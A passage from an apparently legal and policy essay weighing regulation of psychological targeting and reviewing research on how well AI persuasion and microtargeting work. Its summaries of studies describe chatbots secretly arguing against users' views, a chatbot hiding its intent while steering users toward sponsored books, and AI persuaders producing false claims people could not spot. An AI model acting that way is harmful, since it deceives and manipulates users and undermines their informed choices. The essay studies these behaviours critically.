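Any American law against psychological targeting would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising. Candidates have always chosen their audiences, and one who talks about pensions at a retirement home is tailoring a message to people's worries. Lawmakers would need to explain why doing the same with data is different enough to ban. A ban would also let officials who run for election themselves decide which political appeals exploit a weakness.

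The Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) strongly supports this objection. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, because drug companies used them to tailor sales pitches. The Court struck the law down as a burden on speech. A state that stopped campaigns from using personality data would be placing a similar restriction on speakers with a stronger claim to protection.

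A serious reply is that manipulation does a harm that neither lying nor coercion does, and that preventing it can be a strong enough public interest to justify a carefully tailored law. Some manipulation may not be speech at all, since collecting data, sorting people with an algorithm and designing an interface to steer them look more like conduct. Courts also let the government restrict misleading commercial advertising, so the reply works well for the donut shop.

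Regulation is harder to defend when it applies to a political campaign. *Sorrell* weakens the claim that using data to choose an audience is conduct rather than speech, and governments' power to regulate misleading advertising does not extend to political speech. A rule requiring platforms to disclose why a voter received a message would have a better chance of surviving in court than a ban, but it could still fail. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a judge found a state law likely unconstitutional even though it only required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content.

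### The European rules

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, directly regulates how advertisers choose their audience. Online, an advertiser may use personal data to target people only if the company responsible for the data collected it from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive categories, such as political opinions, religion or health, is banned even with consent. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before an election.

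If Maya were European, she would have a simple case against whoever targeted her, because her data came through a friend's app without her consent. She would not need to prove that the burglary stories changed her vote or that a breach had occurred.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This stopped paid political targeting on their services, but small parties that had never profiled anyone also lost a cheap way to reach voters.

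Chiacchiaro, in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, separates laws that regulate the users of an AI system from laws that regulate the system itself. The EU's AI Act does some of both. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if those techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

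The ban applies only where the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even though its wording seems to fit Cambridge Analytica. The Act's preamble describes this chiefly as serious damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. A changed vote does not fit easily into that description, just as it does not fit easily into the harms American courts recognize. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but not ordinary anxiety. The advertising regulation is much stronger against political targeting because it requires consent whether or not the targeting causes harm.

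### Where data-breach law would add something

Kilovaty's proposal overlaps most with the FTC's work on data security. If the agency accepted manipulation as a substantial injury, it could act against a company that lost data useful only for profiling. But individuals cannot sue under Section 5. They could win compensation through a data-breach lawsuit, even from a careless company that had never made a false promise.

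Breach liability also has an advantage that the 2019 abstract does not mention. It penalises a company for failing to guard data without restricting what campaigns say or whom they target, so it avoids most of the First Amendment problem. The problem would return when damages were calculated. To value the harm of manipulating Maya, a jury would have to decide how the burglary stories affected her vote, and so pass judgment on a campaign's political speech. A court could instead compensate her for losing control of her data, but those damages would not be for manipulation.

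## Whether psychological targeting and AI persuasion work

Kilovaty's case for urgency depends on the "volume, efficacy, and sophistication" that the 2019 abstract attributes to online manipulation. If the techniques barely worked, a company that lost voters' data would mostly have exposed those voters to failed attempts at manipulation, and a court would have less reason to call the loss an injury. Cambridge Analytica had the volume, with data on about 30 million American voters, but its efficacy and sophistication are much more doubtful.

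### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Psychologists had reasons to expect psychological targeting to work. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite an estimate that with just 300 Facebook likes, a computer model can predict someone's personality better than their spouse can. In three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people, researchers matched advertisements to people's extraversion or their openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity and a taste for new things. The matched advertisements got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than generic or mismatched ones. But those figures are the best results, and selling someone a product is probably easier than changing their vote.

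Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to reconstruct what Cambridge Analytica had done. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described the firm's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The firm matched Kogan's data to its own voter files by name, date of birth and location. It then used free, standard software to score each voter on personality and partisanship and to find groups of similar people to target.

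The models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Maya would have been in the second group, since she never took the quiz herself. The firm's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The firm claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

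Rinehart makes the sceptics' case in *Cambridge Analytica, a Redux* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart writes that the Trump campaign tested the Republican National Committee's voter data, found it far more accurate than Cambridge Analytica's, and kept the firm in case the party refused to share its data. The firm's executives later conceded that they had never used psychographics for Trump, and Kogan said the profiles had never been good.

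The executives and Kogan had good reason to play down their work after it became a scandal, just as Nix had good reason to exaggerate it while he was selling it. The ICO's evidence is more reliable because much of it came from the firm's computers, but it only partly supports the sceptics. The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of Kogan's data, or models built from it, in the 2016 presidential election, and it found signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to the Republican committee's data. But it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

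In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that received the letter objected that it was too narrow. The letter did not address, for example, a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting. The ICO did not try to measure whether the firm's advertisements changed anyone's vote or kept anyone from voting, so its findings are strong evidence against the firm's sophistication but much weaker evidence against its efficacy.

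### Matching the message to the person

Carrella and colleagues tested efficacy more directly by showing people real political advertisements from Facebook, some of which suited their level of openness, and asking how persuasive each one was. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated the matching advertisements about 0.15 to 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. Carrella and colleagues also cite a review of about 700 tests of tailored messages, which found an average correlation of 0.20 between tailoring and people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour, a modest but not trivial effect.

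Several features of the Carrella experiments favoured targeting. The researchers measured openness with a questionnaire instead of guessing it from likes, and recruited only people who scored unusually high or low. They compared advertisements that suited a participant with ones that didn't, so a good generic advertisement might have done as well as the matching ones. Participants may also call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

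Targeting based on inaccurate profiles may even backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. If Cambridge Analytica's predictions were as poor as its staff feared, some voters would have received advertisements that were less effective on them than generic ones.

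The largest test of personalisation is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). The study had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, in conversations meant to move them towards a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after.

The researchers personalised some models in three ways: they added the participant's opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included those details and nine demographic and political facts, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, raised its effect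 from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain about five times as large as that from personalisation. Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that microtargeting persuaded people much more than a single generic AI message did.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but appears to misread the experiment it cites, in which 900 people took part in debates. It says that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent compared with a persuader that has no personal data. Carrella and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the experiment, say that it compared GPT-4, given personal information, with human debaters. The figure therefore combines the effect of the data with the effect of using an AI. The AI's advantage shrank when it had no personal information, so the data seems to have helped, but by less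 than 81 percent.

Advertisements that ChatGPT wrote for particular personalities have also outperformed untargeted ones. In the last experiment of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, researchers showed advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers to 297 people whose personality scores they already had. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting, which is fair. But the 2025 experiments, which concerned politics, are by far the largest.

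The models received people's opinions, reasons and demographics, not their psychological weaknesses, so the result is strong evidence about microtargeting but weaker evidence about psychographic profiling. Kilovaty could also reply that a small average may hide large effects on a few vulnerable people, or that half a point matters in a close election. Both are possible, but he would need evidence that profiling finds those people and changes their votes.

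### The strength of the persuader

There is much stronger evidence that AI systems can persuade people without exploiting a personality profile. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, they discussed a British policy, usually for about 14 minutes, and the researchers compared how much their opinions changed with how much opinions changed among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

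The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

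AI seems to have won by supplying more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

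Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its use of deception. Most of the AI conversations look like persuasion by that definition. This is less reassuring if the AI gives reasons too fast for people to check and false reasons persuade about as well as true ones. Even so, rapidly giving claims to anyone who will listen is very different from the profiling that worried Kilovaty in 2019.

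*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can influence political behaviour as well as opinions.

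However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers had also paid participants to talk to the AI, which would be hard for a campaign to arrange. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees no evidence that the results carry over to the real world. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but it is unknown how many minds they have changed.

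### Secrecy

Covert persuasion might not need willing listeners. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people over eight weeks in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

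Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

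The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the topic, while the open one had a whole conversation to make its case. The experiment is therefore better evidence that covert persuaders get few opportunities than that hidden arguments fail to persuade.

Hidden influence did work when people came to a chatbot for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered this only to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored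 book, and only about one person in seven noticed any bias.

Secrecy made that chatbot less persuasive, though it still did far better than the search engine. Persuaders often lose little influence by being open. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but taking away its facts did. In experiments described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), an AI persuaded voters even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

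Warnings have done little against targeted advertisements either. Carrella and colleagues showed some participants a pop-up saying that the advertisement seemed to be in a style tailored to appeal to them. The pop-up made no detectable difference in two studies and lowered ratings by 0.06 points on a five-point scale in the third. The participants knew that their personality scores came from a survey they had answered, so people whose data someone had taken might react more strongly. Still, the results are discouraging for disclosure rules. Secrecy may wrong Maya by keeping her from understanding what a campaign is doing to her, but telling her might not change how she responds.

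### What a data-breach remedy would touch

Data-breach law deals mainly with personal data. In the 2025 experiments, personal data added about half a point to the roughly ten-point effect of a conversation with an AI. Part of that data was the participants' own explanations of their opinions, which a chatbot can get by asking, without any breach. Many users volunteer far more.

A breach notice would reduce secrecy a little, but Maya would receive it long before she saw any advertisement, and she would learn from it only that somebody had her data. If a warning on the advertisement itself barely affects people, a notice about the data is unlikely to protect her.

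Better data security would do almost nothing to make AI models less persuasive, because a model that persuades people by producing facts quickly can do so without knowing anything about them. To limit this kind of persuasion, a legislature would have to regulate how companies build persuasive systems or how campaigns use them.

Stolen data could still help an AI persuader choose whom to contact, a use that the experiments on personalisation did not test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI. A campaign with stolen phone numbers and a record of each owner's political views could use its chatbot to contact such people directly shortly before an election, when the effect would have little time to fade. Kilovaty's remedy would be more useful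 against this kind of targeting than against personality profiling, provided legislatures extended it to phone numbers and political opinions.
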